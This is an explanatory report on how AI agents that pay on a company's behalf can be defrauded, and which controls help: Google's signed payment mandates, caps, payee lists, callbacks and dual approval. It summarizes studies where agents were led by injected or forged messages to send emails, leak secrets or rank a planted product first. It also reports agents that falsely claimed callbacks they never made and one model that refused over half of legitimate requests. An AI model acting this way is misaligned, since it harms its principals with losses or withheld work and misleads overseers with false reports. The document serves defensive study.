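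The disagreement is therefore over how many claims a delegate can check. The two researchers expect that any set of checks will cover only some of the stories a criminal can invent, and that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents gain autonomy. Their view is persuasive for a general assistant that reads all of its user's mail and can do almost anything, but less so for a delegate that only pays known suppliers. In that case, the company can list the few facts that matter, such as the account and the amount, and decide in advance how to confirm each one.

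The proof applies equally to a human clerk who sees the same evidence, so it is no reason to prefer clerks to software. A more intelligent model won't help if the evidence is the same in both situations. The two errors also need not be equally harmful. A company might gladly delay many real changes of bank account by a day to avoid one theft, and it can have its delegate pass doubtful cases to a person.

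The results from SEA show both the trade-off and a way to improve it. With safety instructions, GPT-5.4 resisted almost all the Chinese attacks, but it also refused more than half of legitimate requests. He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for checking claims during the conversation. The criminal's success rate against it fell from 84.3 to 38.8 percent, while it refused only 5 percent of legitimate requests. The model had learned to seek more evidence, whereas the proof assumes that the evidence is fixed. It is still not ready to pay invoices unsupervised, because criminals can deceive it in more than a third of such attempts.

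Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 tasks that did not include sending anything, and had a second copy of the same model write emails to make it send a message anyway. The first versions of these emails worked less than 1 percent of the time. After repeated revision, the attacker succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, often because the assistant mistook a forged statement for its user's own words. The best emails also worked on three other models, without further revision, in 63.3 to 92.6 percent of cases. The attacker had the unusual advantage of being able to read the assistant's instructions, and it only had to make the assistant send an email, not money.

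Clearer instructions prevented some other failures. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a task the user had authorized and to send an outsider a message the user had not approved. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34 percent of the scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 65 percent. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, GPT-5.4 stopped sending them and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12 percent. These scenarios involved no impersonation, so they show only that a user can prevent some unauthorized actions by stating the limits.

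### Comparison with people, and the Binance theft

The main results of SEA, ClawSafety and DTap cover only AI agents, so they do not show whether employees would have done better. A fair test would give people and agents the same requests, records and powers, and include legitimate requests to see how many each group would refuse.

Tests also don't show how criminals will behave. In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in an attack that involved one of its own AI tools. Binance said that the hackers first used a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the interview was with a software engineer and that the hackers were North Korean. *Binance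 details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (Betz, 2026) adds that an employee's compromised computer and the internal AI tool allegedly made the theft possible.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert also describes Binance's own AI tools as part of the hack. The false identity in these accounts deceived a person, as in older frauds, and the hack is not a confirmed case of a criminal posing to an AI agent as its principal.

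The distinction affects which controls would help. If the thieves gave the tool orders from the employee's computer, they may have been using his real access. The tool could then have checked the account ID, found it correct, and obeyed. In that case, limiting what the tool could do for any one employee would have helped more than checking his identity more carefully.

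## Signed payment mandates: Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Most of the frauds described so far worked because a person or an agent treated a message as proof that someone with authority had approved a payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, replaces the message with a digital signature that other companies' software can check. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's owner signed that exact text, because changing even one digit of the amount makes the signature invalid.

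In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a mandate is a signed text that states what the delegate may buy or pay. Someone impersonating the chief executive may still deceive the delegate, but can't sign a mandate. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, and treats every AI agent as a potential attacker.

Google released the current version, v0.2, in April 2026, when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys (a replacement for passwords). The Alliance gave the work to its payments group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa (FIDO Alliance, 2026). PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* points out that the donation also helps Google keep its place in this market.

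### Who signs what

AP2 divides the roles in a purchase among several parties. The delegate finds the goods and assembles the order. The merchant sells them, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the principal's payment details. The principal approves purchases on a "trusted surface", a screen run by software that doesn't use an AI model. One company can play several of these roles.

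If the principal is present, a card purchase goes like this:

1. The delegate fills a cart, and the merchant signs the order, including the items and prices.
2. The delegate drafts a checkout mandate, which covers the order, and a payment mandate, which states the payee, the amount and the card.
3. The trusted surface shows both to the principal, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs them with the principal's key.
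4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and gives the delegate a token, a payment code that works only for this purchase.
5. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches its order and passes the token to its processor, which checks the payment mandate again. The merchant and the processor each sign a receipt.

The payment network may see the payment mandate but does not need the shopping list, so the mandate instead contains a hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed order. Any change to the order would produce a different hash. In a dispute, the parties can use the hash to match the two mandates and reconstruct what the principal approved, though this does not settle how much legal weight the evidence carries.

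AP2 also lets the company that provides the delegate sign mandates with its own key after obtaining the principal's consent. Merchants and wallets must then trust that the company obtained this consent. AP2 forbids giving the AI model access to the company's key, because the model could then issue mandates that nobody had approved.

### Purchases while the principal is away

Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents purchases made while the principal is absent as the main addition in v0.2, giving the example of buying limited-run tickets as soon as they go on sale. The principal cannot approve a finished order in advance, so he signs an "open" mandate that sets limits. When the delegate finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" mandate for that order with its own key and presents both mandates. The open mandate contains the delegate's public key,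 so a thief who copied it could not use it with another agent.

The principal can limit the payees, amount, cards and payment dates, and can set a frequency and total budget for repeat purchases. The checkout mandate can restrict the merchants and products. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample mandates in the documentation last one hour.

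The credential provider and the merchant must use ordinary code to compare the closed mandates with the open ones, even if they use AI models for other work. A persuasive email therefore has no effect on the comparison. If they do not recognize a type of limit, they must treat it as failed.

### A false executive asks for $4,800

Suppose a principal wants a delegate to buy office supplies for up to $500 from two named sellers. The open payment mandate lists the two sellers as permitted payees and sets the maximum at 50,000, because AP2 counts in cents. The open checkout mandate lists the sellers and the acceptable products. It has to name particular products because v0.2 has no built-in way to restrict purchases to a category such as "office supplies", though developers can add one.

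An impostor posing as the chief executive then tells the delegate that a new supplier needs $4,800 today, and the delegate believes him completely. It signs a closed payment mandate for 480,000 cents to the new supplier and sends it to the credential provider with the open mandate. The provider finds that the supplier is not on the list and that the amount is more than nine times the maximum. Either violation is enough for it to refuse, so it returns an error and releases no token, and the supplier cannot collect payment.

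The supplier is also supposed to check the checkout mandate, but a criminal posing as a supplier would skip that check. The protection comes from the credential provider, which the criminal does not control. If the criminal split the sum into ten payments of $480, each would be below the maximum, but the payee would still not match the mandate. The delegate can't sign a broader mandate either, because it does not have the principal's key.

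All this assumes that the delegate has no other way to pay. If it can also log in to the company's bank account, it can send the $4,800 from there. A criminal could also claim that his shop does not support mandates. AP2 then allows a fallback to an ordinary checkout completed by a person, but a delegate with a saved card number might try to complete that checkout itself.

AP2 was designed first for card payments, and its documentation still lists real-time bank transfers as a planned feature. The companies in the SEC's investigation lost their money by wire transfer. A company that adopted AP2 for its delegate's card purchases would still need separate controls on its bank account.

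### What the checks would let through

The delegate could still make a bad purchase within the mandate, such as paying one of the named sellers $480 for toner worth $100, and all the signatures would be valid. A seller that processes its own payments might also learn the $500 maximum from the payment mandate. That would be too late to raise the price of that order, but the seller could charge more for the next one.

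A deceived delegate might also try to use the same mandate twice. Under AP2, the delegate's software should not sign a second purchase unless the first has been rejected, but credential providers and networks are only permitted, not required, to block overlapping purchases. If a budget covers repeat purchases, someone has to keep a running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a $300 monthly grocery budget, where a fourth purchase could exceed the limit even though the payment credential is still valid. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has proposed a shared record of what the consumer authorized. It says its draft framework would complement signed mandates.

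Developers can also set the limits incorrectly. The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. The budget example gives 1000.00 and does not specify cents or dollars. A developer who confused the two could set a limit a hundred times too high, and the credential provider would enforce that incorrect limit.

Supplier impersonation could also get around the payee list. AP2 identifies a payee by an ID, a name and optionally a website, but not by a bank account. If a criminal persuaded someone to change the account linked to an approved seller, the payment would still match the mandate. This would be difficult with cards, because the criminal would need a payment processor to accept him as that seller. With bank transfers, it would be the same fraud that false suppliers committed against the companies the SEC investigated.

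The criminal could also try to deceive the principal. After the refusal, the delegate might ask the principal to sign a new mandate for $4,800. The trusted surface would show the unfamiliar payee and the amount, so the principal would have a good chance of noticing the fraud. But Pathé's managers knew both details, and the company still paid. A signature can prove who approved a payment, but not that the signer understood what it was for. None of the limits in v0.2 requires a second person's signature, so a company that wants dual approval has to add it.

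### The "Whispers of Wealth" study

Because the delegate drafts the mandates, someone who deceives it early enough can influence what the principal is asked to sign. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested this on a shopping system they built to AP2's specification. The system had four agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash: one to shop, one to represent the merchant, one to process payments and one to hold users' payment details. They ran ten trials under each of three conditions, always with the same task of finding basketball shoes for outdoor use.

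With honest product descriptions, the system made sensible recommendations. The researchers then posed as a dishonest merchant and hid an instruction in one product's description telling the agent to rank that product first. The agent obeyed in all ten trials. In six of them, the choice clearly contradicted the buyer's request, for example by ignoring the brand he wanted.

In the third condition, a dishonest user tried to obtain other people's data. The system disclosed it in two of ten trials and partially attempted to retrieve it in three more. In one failure, the user claimed someone else's identity and the system accepted it without checking again. This resembles the impersonation of Ash's owner on Discord, but it is weak evidence about signatures, because a payment mandate does not control who may read a customer's address.

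Debi and colleagues conclude that AP2 protects the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that leads to it. A deceived model can produce a valid mandate that does not reflect what the user wanted.

The experiment supports this only in part. The researchers measured which shoes the agent ranked first, not which shoes people bought. The principal was present in the purchases they tested and would still have seen the order before signing. The study does not show how many buyers would have noticed the wrong brand, and it covers only one model and one implementation. Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 percent. The attacks were handwritten, so a more determined attacker might do better.

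The argument is right about choices within the limits, but it does not apply to the $4,800 payment. There, the deceived delegate drafts the closed mandate, and the credential provider refuses it because of limits the principal signed earlier. The danger is greater if the criminal reaches the delegate before the principal signs those limits. The delegate might then list the false supplier among twenty sellers, and a busy principal might approve the list without reading it. A company can avoid this by taking the list from its purchasing records instead of letting the delegate write it.

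Version 0.2 came out about three months after the study. Its documentation does not present the changes as a reply, but it describes much the same risk, that prompt injection can make an agent choose a malicious product. According to the documentation, the signed limits cap the loss. Debi and colleagues recommend going beyond a cap by filtering the outside text that agents read and having separate software check each request for sensitive data.

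### Adoption, and the Mastercard and Visa schemes

AP2 is still at an early stage. Its documentation includes sample agents that developers can try with simulated payment companies, and describes purchases that users fully delegate to agents as something for the near future. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, writes that Mastercard and Visa already have agent payments in real use, but that companies hesitate whenever the stakes are high. In a survey cited in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56 percent of consumers would let an AI agent search for and compare products, but only 37 percent would let it authorize payments. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win.

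The card companies' schemes differ in whose identity they establish. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google to work with AP2, focuses on the principal. After a biometric check, it combines the consumer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record, according to the FIDO Alliance. If the principal is absent, the merchant can use this information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

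Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol focuses on identifying the agent to the merchant, so the merchant can tell it from an unknown bot. AP2 leaves that task to other systems. *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a guide from the vendor Eco, calls the two protocols complementary.

Identifying the agent would stop a criminal's program from posing as a company's delegate, but it would not prevent the $4,800 payment, because the company's real delegate would be placing the order. A record of the principal's instructions could stop the payment, since the order would not match them. But none of these schemes checks who is emailing the delegate, so someone impersonating an executive can still ask it for the customer list.

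## Which payment controls carry over to an AI delegate

Signed mandates so far work mainly for card purchases, so a company whose AI delegate pays suppliers by bank transfer still depends on the controls it uses for its own staff. In January 2026, the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) asked 465 finance professionals which measures their organizations used against BEC and how well those measures worked.

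| Control | Organizations using it | Users who rate it effective or very effective |
|---|---|---|
| Policy to verify changes to invoices, bank details and contact details | 96% | 91% |
| Staff training on fraudulent emails | 96% | 84% |
| Callback to a number from official records | 94% | 94% |
| Senior sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 84% |
| Ban on starting payments because of an email | 91% | 88% |
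| Passcode known only to payer and payee | 42% | 78% |

These ratings are opinions, often from people who run the controls. But the survey shows that nearly all of these organizations have such rules, so one that loses money to BEC today probably had a rule against it, like the nine companies the SEC investigated.

Companies designed these payment controls for people, and each control depends on some quality of the person who applies it. An AI delegate may lack that quality or have more of it than any clerk.

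### Callback verification

A callback works if the caller uses a number the criminal did not supply and reaches someone who would say if the request were false. Users rate it above every other measure in the survey, and 63 percent call it very effective.

One respondent described how the rule can go wrong. Someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and the accounts payable staff confirmed them by calling the number in the email. The company avoided a loss by luck. Its system failed to store the new details properly, so the first payment went to the right account. When the criminal complained, the company sent him a wire, but it was returned because his account could not receive wires. Nobody spoke to the real client until after the wire came back.

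An employee has to remember which number to call, and a convincing email makes that easy to forget. An AI delegate left to choose the number is no more reliable. In the SEA tests, agents seldom checked claims, and some reported calls they had never made. The payment software should therefore take the number from the supplier record, start the call itself, and hold the payment until the call has a result.

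The counterparty must not be able to edit that record. If suppliers can update their own details through a website, a criminal with a supplier's password can change the telephone number first and the bank account a week later, and the callback will reach the criminal. A new number should not be used for callbacks until someone has confirmed it by calling the old one.

The person who answers the call must also be able to refuse to confirm the request. This will be harder to ensure as suppliers let AI agents answer their phones, because an agent might agree that the new account ends in 4417 without looking it up. It is safer to ask which account the company should pay and compare the answer with the request. A call to check an executive's order has to reach the executive or someone else who would know about the deal.

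An AI delegate that knows a shared passcode can be talked into revealing it, although passcodes seem well suited to software. In the ClawSafety tests, a familiar name was enough to get secrets out of an agent. The payment software could hold the code instead and tell the delegate only whether the caller gave the right one.

### Dual approval

A second approver helps only with requests that deceive the first approver but not the second. Suppose a fraudulent request deceives each of two approvers with probability p. If their errors are independent, it deceives both with probability p². That probability is higher if the approvers tend to be deceived by the same requests, and it rises with the correlation between their errors.

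*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on groups of AI validators, defines r as the covariance of two validators' failures divided by the product of their standard deviations. When both fail with probability p, each failure has variance p(1 − p), so the covariance is r·p(1 − p). The covariance is also the probability that both fail minus p². Therefore:

P(both deceived) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each approver misses 20 percent of frauds (p = 0.2) and their errors are independent, a fraud gets past both 4 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of r = 0.8, that rises to 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.168, or 16.8 percent. The second approver then stops only about a sixth of the frauds that deceive the first. A single approver who fails 10 percent of the time would be safer than these two together.

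For validators from the same model family, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* recommends assuming a high r, up to 1, without better evidence. Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive that ran on the same model as the shopkeeper it supervised, illustrates why. Using a second approver from another developer should reduce r, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60 percent is not an estimate of r, because it leaves out how often both models are wrong on the same question and comes from exam questions rather than invoice checks.

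Approvers with nothing in common can still fail together, because some frauds are more convincing than others. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a result by Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make independently developed programs fail together. Suppose half of all false invoices deceive 40 percent of approvers and the other half deceive nobody. Each approver then fails 20 percent of the time, but two who decide separately both fail in 8 percent of cases, twice the 4 percent a company would get by multiplying their error rates.

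When AI models approve payments, the evidence they read seems to matter more than who built them. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this with twelve small models from four families. Each model checked a proposed payment against one of three sources of evidence, such as the invoice, the company's supplier record or the supplier's website. Every attack that reliably got a model to approve a fraud came through one source and deceived only models that read that source. Three leading commercial models and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the same pattern. Two cheaper models would therefore protect a company from a forged invoice better than three excellent models that all read the invoice, if one of the two reads the supplier record.

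Zanolini turned this into a rule that a payment needs approval from models that have read at least two different sources between them. On new data, the rule blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments. The best rule based on counting votes was equally safe but blocked 7.4 percent, because misleading notes could cause many of the small models to refuse good payments. With one such note, the only models that still approved had all read the same source, so no rule based only on the twelve models could have been both safe and useful against every attack. Adding an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields with the records solved this, because the wording of a note doesn't affect the comparison.

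Zanolini's tests assume that the original request is genuine, so they cover supplier impersonation but not hacked or deceived requesters. If someone posing as the chief executive has convinced an employee to arrange a new deal, the order, contract and invoice may all match. The second approver then needs a way to ask the real executive, and needs to be free to refuse, as the subordinates in one of the SEC's cases were not.

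### Payment limits

A limit on each payment relies partly on the clerk being slow. Almost any clerk would wonder why they were typing in 200 payments of $80 to the same stranger, but an AI delegate can send them in minutes. Under a limit like the $80 one on Claudius's orders, the principal would lose $16,000 even though every payment was within the limit.

A cumulative cap closes this gap. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for online services, formally states that if software checks the budget before each payment becomes final, accepted payments can never total more than the budget, whatever the agent requests. With a $500 budget, the software accepts six payments of $80 and refuses the seventh.

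If the $500 budget renews every day, a criminal can still get his 200 payments in 34 days, at six a day. The company therefore also needs a monthly cap, set well below thirty times the daily one. *AESP* (2026), another payment design for agents, keeps rolling totals for the day, week and month. Its software also reserves the money as soon as it approves a request, so that two simultaneous requests can't both be approved against the same last $80.

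A company can unintentionally undo a spending cap by adding delegates or policies. Fifty delegates with a $500 budget each can lose $25,000 to one message that deceives them all, so the company also needs a cap on their combined spending. Under *AESP*, a delegate may have several policies, and a payment goes through if any one of them permits it. A generous emergency policy therefore overrides a strict everyday one, unless something other than the delegate decides what counts as an emergency.

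Caps also limit losses that involve no fraud. An AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). The payment was apparently a mistake, and a cap would have stopped it without anyone having to work out the cause.

The delegate must not be able to change its own cap. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing such limits as close to the wallet as possible. For a bank account, that means setting them at the bank or in the payment software. The company should also set them before the delegate makes its first payment. Several banks require new customers to do this, which Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, considers good practice.

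### Payee-name checks

A payee-name check assumes that the payer knows the right name and will stop if the bank reports a different one. The United Kingdom has used such a check, called Confirmation of Payee, since 2020. Pay.UK, which runs the check, reports in *Confirmation of Payee* (2025) that it covers more than 99 percent of organizations that initiate payments on the country's instant payment network. It also reports a 53 percent fall in its measure of claims to recover misdirected payments.

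That figure is mainly about mistakes, and the evidence on fraud is weaker. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator found that Confirmation of Payee had helped prevent an even larger increase in scams but would not be enough alone, according to Vixio, a regulatory news service. A later British study of anti-scam policies, by Frontier Economics, did not cover the check.

Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, processed 57.4 million requests in the first five months, according to its *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* (2026). In a survey, 68 percent of Latvians said they had noticed the check, and half of those said that it or a similar service had helped prevent incorrect transfers. Again, typing errors may account for most of these.

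The check also produces many warnings. Worldline, which supplies the technology, reports in *Verification of Payee is now live in the Eurozone* that 61 percent of names matched fully at launch, 25 percent nearly matched and 14 percent did not match. Fraud is far rarer than one payment in seven, so nearly all of these mismatches must have been harmless, for example because the payer entered a trading name. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports little effect on the number of transfers after a few weeks. Some payers presumably corrected the name and tried again, but others probably ignored the warning.

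A delegate can be made to take every warning seriously, unlike people who see many false alarms. But stopping at every name mismatch might hold up one payment in seven. The company can reduce these delays by confirming each supplier's exact account name once, storing it, and requiring a full match from then on. A near match deserves a person's attention when the payee is new, because criminals can choose company names that resemble a supplier's.

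The name must come from the company's records. If the delegate copies both the name and the account number from a criminal's invoice, the two will match, and the bank's confirmation will make the payment look safer. The delegate also should not accept an explanation, such as a new parent company, from the person asking for the money. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) states that the payer, not the bank, remains responsible for the decision.

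Finally, the payment software needs a rule for when the name check is unavailable. FIN-FSA found that several banks had outages and trouble matching names reliably when they introduced the check. Without a rule, a delegate might treat the lack of a warning as a match, whereas a clerk might wait and try again.

### Fixed lists of payees, and the power to change them

A fixed payee list limits the delegate to payees the company has already approved. With human staff, this control relies on the clerk checking the list and not making exceptions. Software outside the delegate can enforce the list on every payment.

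*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested this with attacks from a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI agent at a simulated bank into sending money where it should not. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of these attempts on 14 models, with and without a program that checked each transfer against the list and other limits. At the three contest levels that had a list, the models paid a forbidden payee in 140 of 76,842 trials without the program and in none of 69,297 with it.

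Uchibeke's company makes the program, and any correct program of this kind should achieve a zero. The models' own record is more informative. They paid forbidden payees in only about 0.2 percent of trials, but 2 of the 790 contest sessions produced half of those failures. A low average is little reassurance, because a criminal who finds one story that works can use it again.

The program let through 25,370 payments to permitted payees, so it did not reach zero by blocking everything. However, it cannot stop an improper payment to a permitted payee. At the level with the most detailed rules, 809 of 1,293 contest messages led all 14 models to pay the permitted payee. Those payments may have been legitimate under the rules, but the list would have allowed them either way. Stopping a criminal who has an accomplice at an approved supplier, or a supplier who sends the same invoice twice, requires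 a different control.

Most criminals will instead try to get onto the list, or to change the account behind a name already on it. Companies guard against this by having one employee change account details and another make payments. This fails if the two don't check each other's work. One of the AFP's respondents reported that a criminal took over a supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which passed "all approval steps". The criminal also asked to change the supplier's bank account, and someone entered the change before the treasury department could confirm it.

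A delegate that pays invoices should therefore have no permission to edit supplier records, directly or indirectly. If it can send instructions to a second delegate that maintains the records, a criminal who persuades the first can reach the second through a source it trusts. Fraudsters posing as suppliers reached accounting this way when purchasing staff forwarded their requests. The second delegate should accept a change only after a callback, no matter who forwarded the request.

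Adding a payee or changing an account widens what the delegate can do with the company's money. *AESP* requires a human to authorize any change that broadens an agent's permissions, with a biometric check for some changes. Human approval is sensible here because a supplier changes banks far less often than it sends invoices. The payee list should contain account numbers as well as names.

### Waiting periods and recall

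A waiting period gives someone time to discover a fraud before the money leaves. AFP advises companies to set standard turnaround times for payments and look closely at urgent ones, though it gives no figure for how many frauds this stops. AFP assumes that a person may have second thoughts, as the Snapchat employee did, but only after sending the payroll file.

An AI delegate that rereads the same correspondence a day later will probably reach the same conclusion, so delaying a payment helps only if someone else receives new information in the meantime. For example, when a supplier's account changes, the payment software can notify the supplier's old contacts and hold the first payment to the new account for two days. This gives the real supplier a chance to object, unless the criminal controls every address that receives the notice.

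Once the money has gone, the company can ask its bank to recall it. In the United States, the FBI can also ask the receiving bank to freeze it. In 2025 the FBI did this for 3,574 domestic transfers or groups of transfers worth $833 million, and banks froze $507 million, or 61 percent, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. For money sent abroad, the FBI's annual report lists 326 incidents and $172 million frozen. About $331 million was at stake abroad (the total minus the domestic losses), so the success rate there was about 52 percent.

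These rates cover only cases in which the FBI started the process. They include frauds other than BEC, and frozen money does not always reach the victim. In AFP's survey, 30 percent of organizations that had experienced payment fraud recovered more than three quarters of what they lost, while 20 percent recovered nothing.

Recovering a fraudulent payment can depend on chance. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a criminal's account. A month earlier, the FBI had asked for a freeze on the same account over a fraud on a home buyer in Missouri. The receiving bank therefore questioned the wire, and the city's bank was able to recall it. In an August 2025 case, home buyers had sent more than $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers. Their real lawyers contacted the receiving bank without success, but the full amount was still in the account when the FBI asked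 for a freeze.

Recalling a payment depends on noticing the fraud quickly, and software could do this better than people. A separate program could compare every payment with the supplier record and alert the bank to a mismatch within seconds. But it would have to work from records the criminal has not altered. A deceived delegate might also spread the money so widely that recall becomes difficult. The FBI describes account takeovers with 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks. An employee could hardly make that many by hand, but a delegate could, so the company should also limit how many new accounts the delegate can pay in a day.

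A company should also be cautious about letting a delegate pay new payees by cryptocurrency or instant transfer, since the recipient may move the money elsewhere before anyone can ask for it back.

### Staff training and model training

Most organizations in the AFP survey that train their staff consider the training effective. The best trial available suggests that they are too optimistic.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an eight-month experiment on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. The employer randomly divided them into five groups and sent them ten different simulated phishing emails. In four groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or about that specific email. Those who clicked in the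 fifth group saw only an error message.

Employees in the training groups clicked on average 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the untrained group, a relative reduction of about 9.5 percent. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2 percent of employees clicked in a message about resetting an Outlook password, while around 31 percent clicked in one about vacation policy, with or without training. Employees who had recently completed the required annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

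One reason was that few people studied the material. More than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but conscientious employees may have been both more likely to finish and less likely to click. The trial also measured clicks on links, and an accounts clerk may be more careful with a wire transfer. Even so, it shows that a company can be satisfied with a control that achieves very little, which is a reason to be cautious about the survey's other ratings.

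Training an AI model changes the model directly, so it cannot skip the training as an employee can by closing the page after seven seconds. Every copy of the model gets the same benefit, and developers can test the trained model on thousands of false requests before a company relies on it. The gains can also be much larger than those at the hospital. In the SEA tests, rewarding a small model for checking claims cut the criminal's success rate by more than half.

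The comparison is fairer in two other respects. The hospital's results depended heavily on which email people received, and a model trained on known frauds may likewise fail against an unfamiliar story. Also, most companies write instructions for the model they use rather than training it. This is closer to handing a new employee a policy document, and companies may have to retest the instructions whenever the developer updates the model.

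Uniform training also leaves every copy of the model with the same weaknesses. Better training still helps because it reduces p in the formula for dual approval, but it can't replace a limit that holds after the model has been deceived.

### What the controls cost

Every control also stops or delays some honest payments, as even Zanolini's two-source rule did. Someone then has to resolve each one, and an unpaid supplier may charge interest or stop delivering. In Britain, stronger bank controls against scams seem to have made some payments more cumbersome, but Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found limited evidence of serious wider harm to consumers or businesses.

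Asking a person whenever there is any doubt can backfire, because people who have to approve many harmless requests stop reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second reviewer is likely to approve a malicious action without noticing, so more oversight can reduce safety. The comparison is a thought experiment, but Perplexity and Anthropic both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

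Some users give up on approvals entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with file-handling agents. Failures in the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went through automatically, in some cases because users had switched off approval prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do.

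Better approval prompts would help people review payments. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The two-hundredth payment of $80 looks like the first, so an approver needs to see the running total. For a changed account, the approver needs to see the old number, the new one, and who confirmed the change through which contact. The payment software should assemble this from the company's records. If the delegate writes the summary, a criminal who has deceived it in effect controls what the approver reads. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that human oversight is meaningful only if the person can see what is happening independently of the agent.

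A company can limit approval prompts by reserving them for rare and dangerous events, mainly new payees, changed accounts and higher caps. Routine payments to a known account can then go through without human approval, as long as they match an order and stay within the cumulative cap. This preserves most of the benefit of delegation when the delegate pays the same forty suppliers every month.

Limiting payments to a list of approved payees preserves much less of the value of a delegate that is supposed to find new suppliers or bargains, because almost every good find is a payee not on the list. The company could give such a delegate a small separate budget for unlisted payees, say $300 a month in total, payable only by a card that allows disputes. A criminal who completely deceives the delegate could then take at most $300 a month, and the company can compare that loss with what the delegate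 saves by shopping around.

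## Buyer against seller: Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford

When the controls fail and nobody can recall the money, the buyer has paid but the supplier has received nothing, and the two must settle who bears the loss. The leading US ruling on such a dispute concerns the sale of twenty cars between two Ford dealers.

### How the hacker ran both sides of the conversation

Beau Townsend Ford, in Ohio, offered 75 surplus Ford Explorers to other dealers. On September 25, 2015, Don Hinds Ford, in Indiana, agreed by email to buy 20 of them for $736,225.40. The seller, Jeff Columbro, and the buyer, John Colglazier, already knew each other. But their dealerships had traded only one or two cars at a time, and Don Hinds had usually paid by check on delivery, according to the appeals court's ruling, *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (Siler, 2018).

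A hacker had had access to Columbro's mailbox since August 3 or earlier. On September 28, the hacker opened a Gmail account in Colglazier's name and set up rules in the mailbox that sent every email from Don Hinds to Columbro's deleted items folder and a copy to the Gmail account. The hacker then passed on only the emails he wanted Columbro to see. Columbro never noticed the new address because his email program displayed the sender as "John Colglazier".

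When Colglazier wrote that he would pay by check, the hacker replied from Columbro's real email address, "Due to some tax related procedures we will prefer a wire transfer". The money was to go to a Texas account in the name of K.B. Key Logistics LLC, which supposedly did business as Beau Townsend Ford. The buyer later explained that many dealerships trade under another name or belong to a larger group, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio in *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln Inc. v. Don Hinds Ford, Inc* (2017).

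Don Hinds's bank had a daily transfer limit, so the office manager sent the money in three parts, on October 5, 6 and 7. The buyer therefore had two chances to discover the fraud before all the money was gone. She sent Columbro a confirmation of each transfer, but the hacker intercepted them and replied that the money had arrived. On those days, Don Hinds's drivers were also at Beau Townsend's premises collecting the cars, and a question to the office there could have exposed the hacker.

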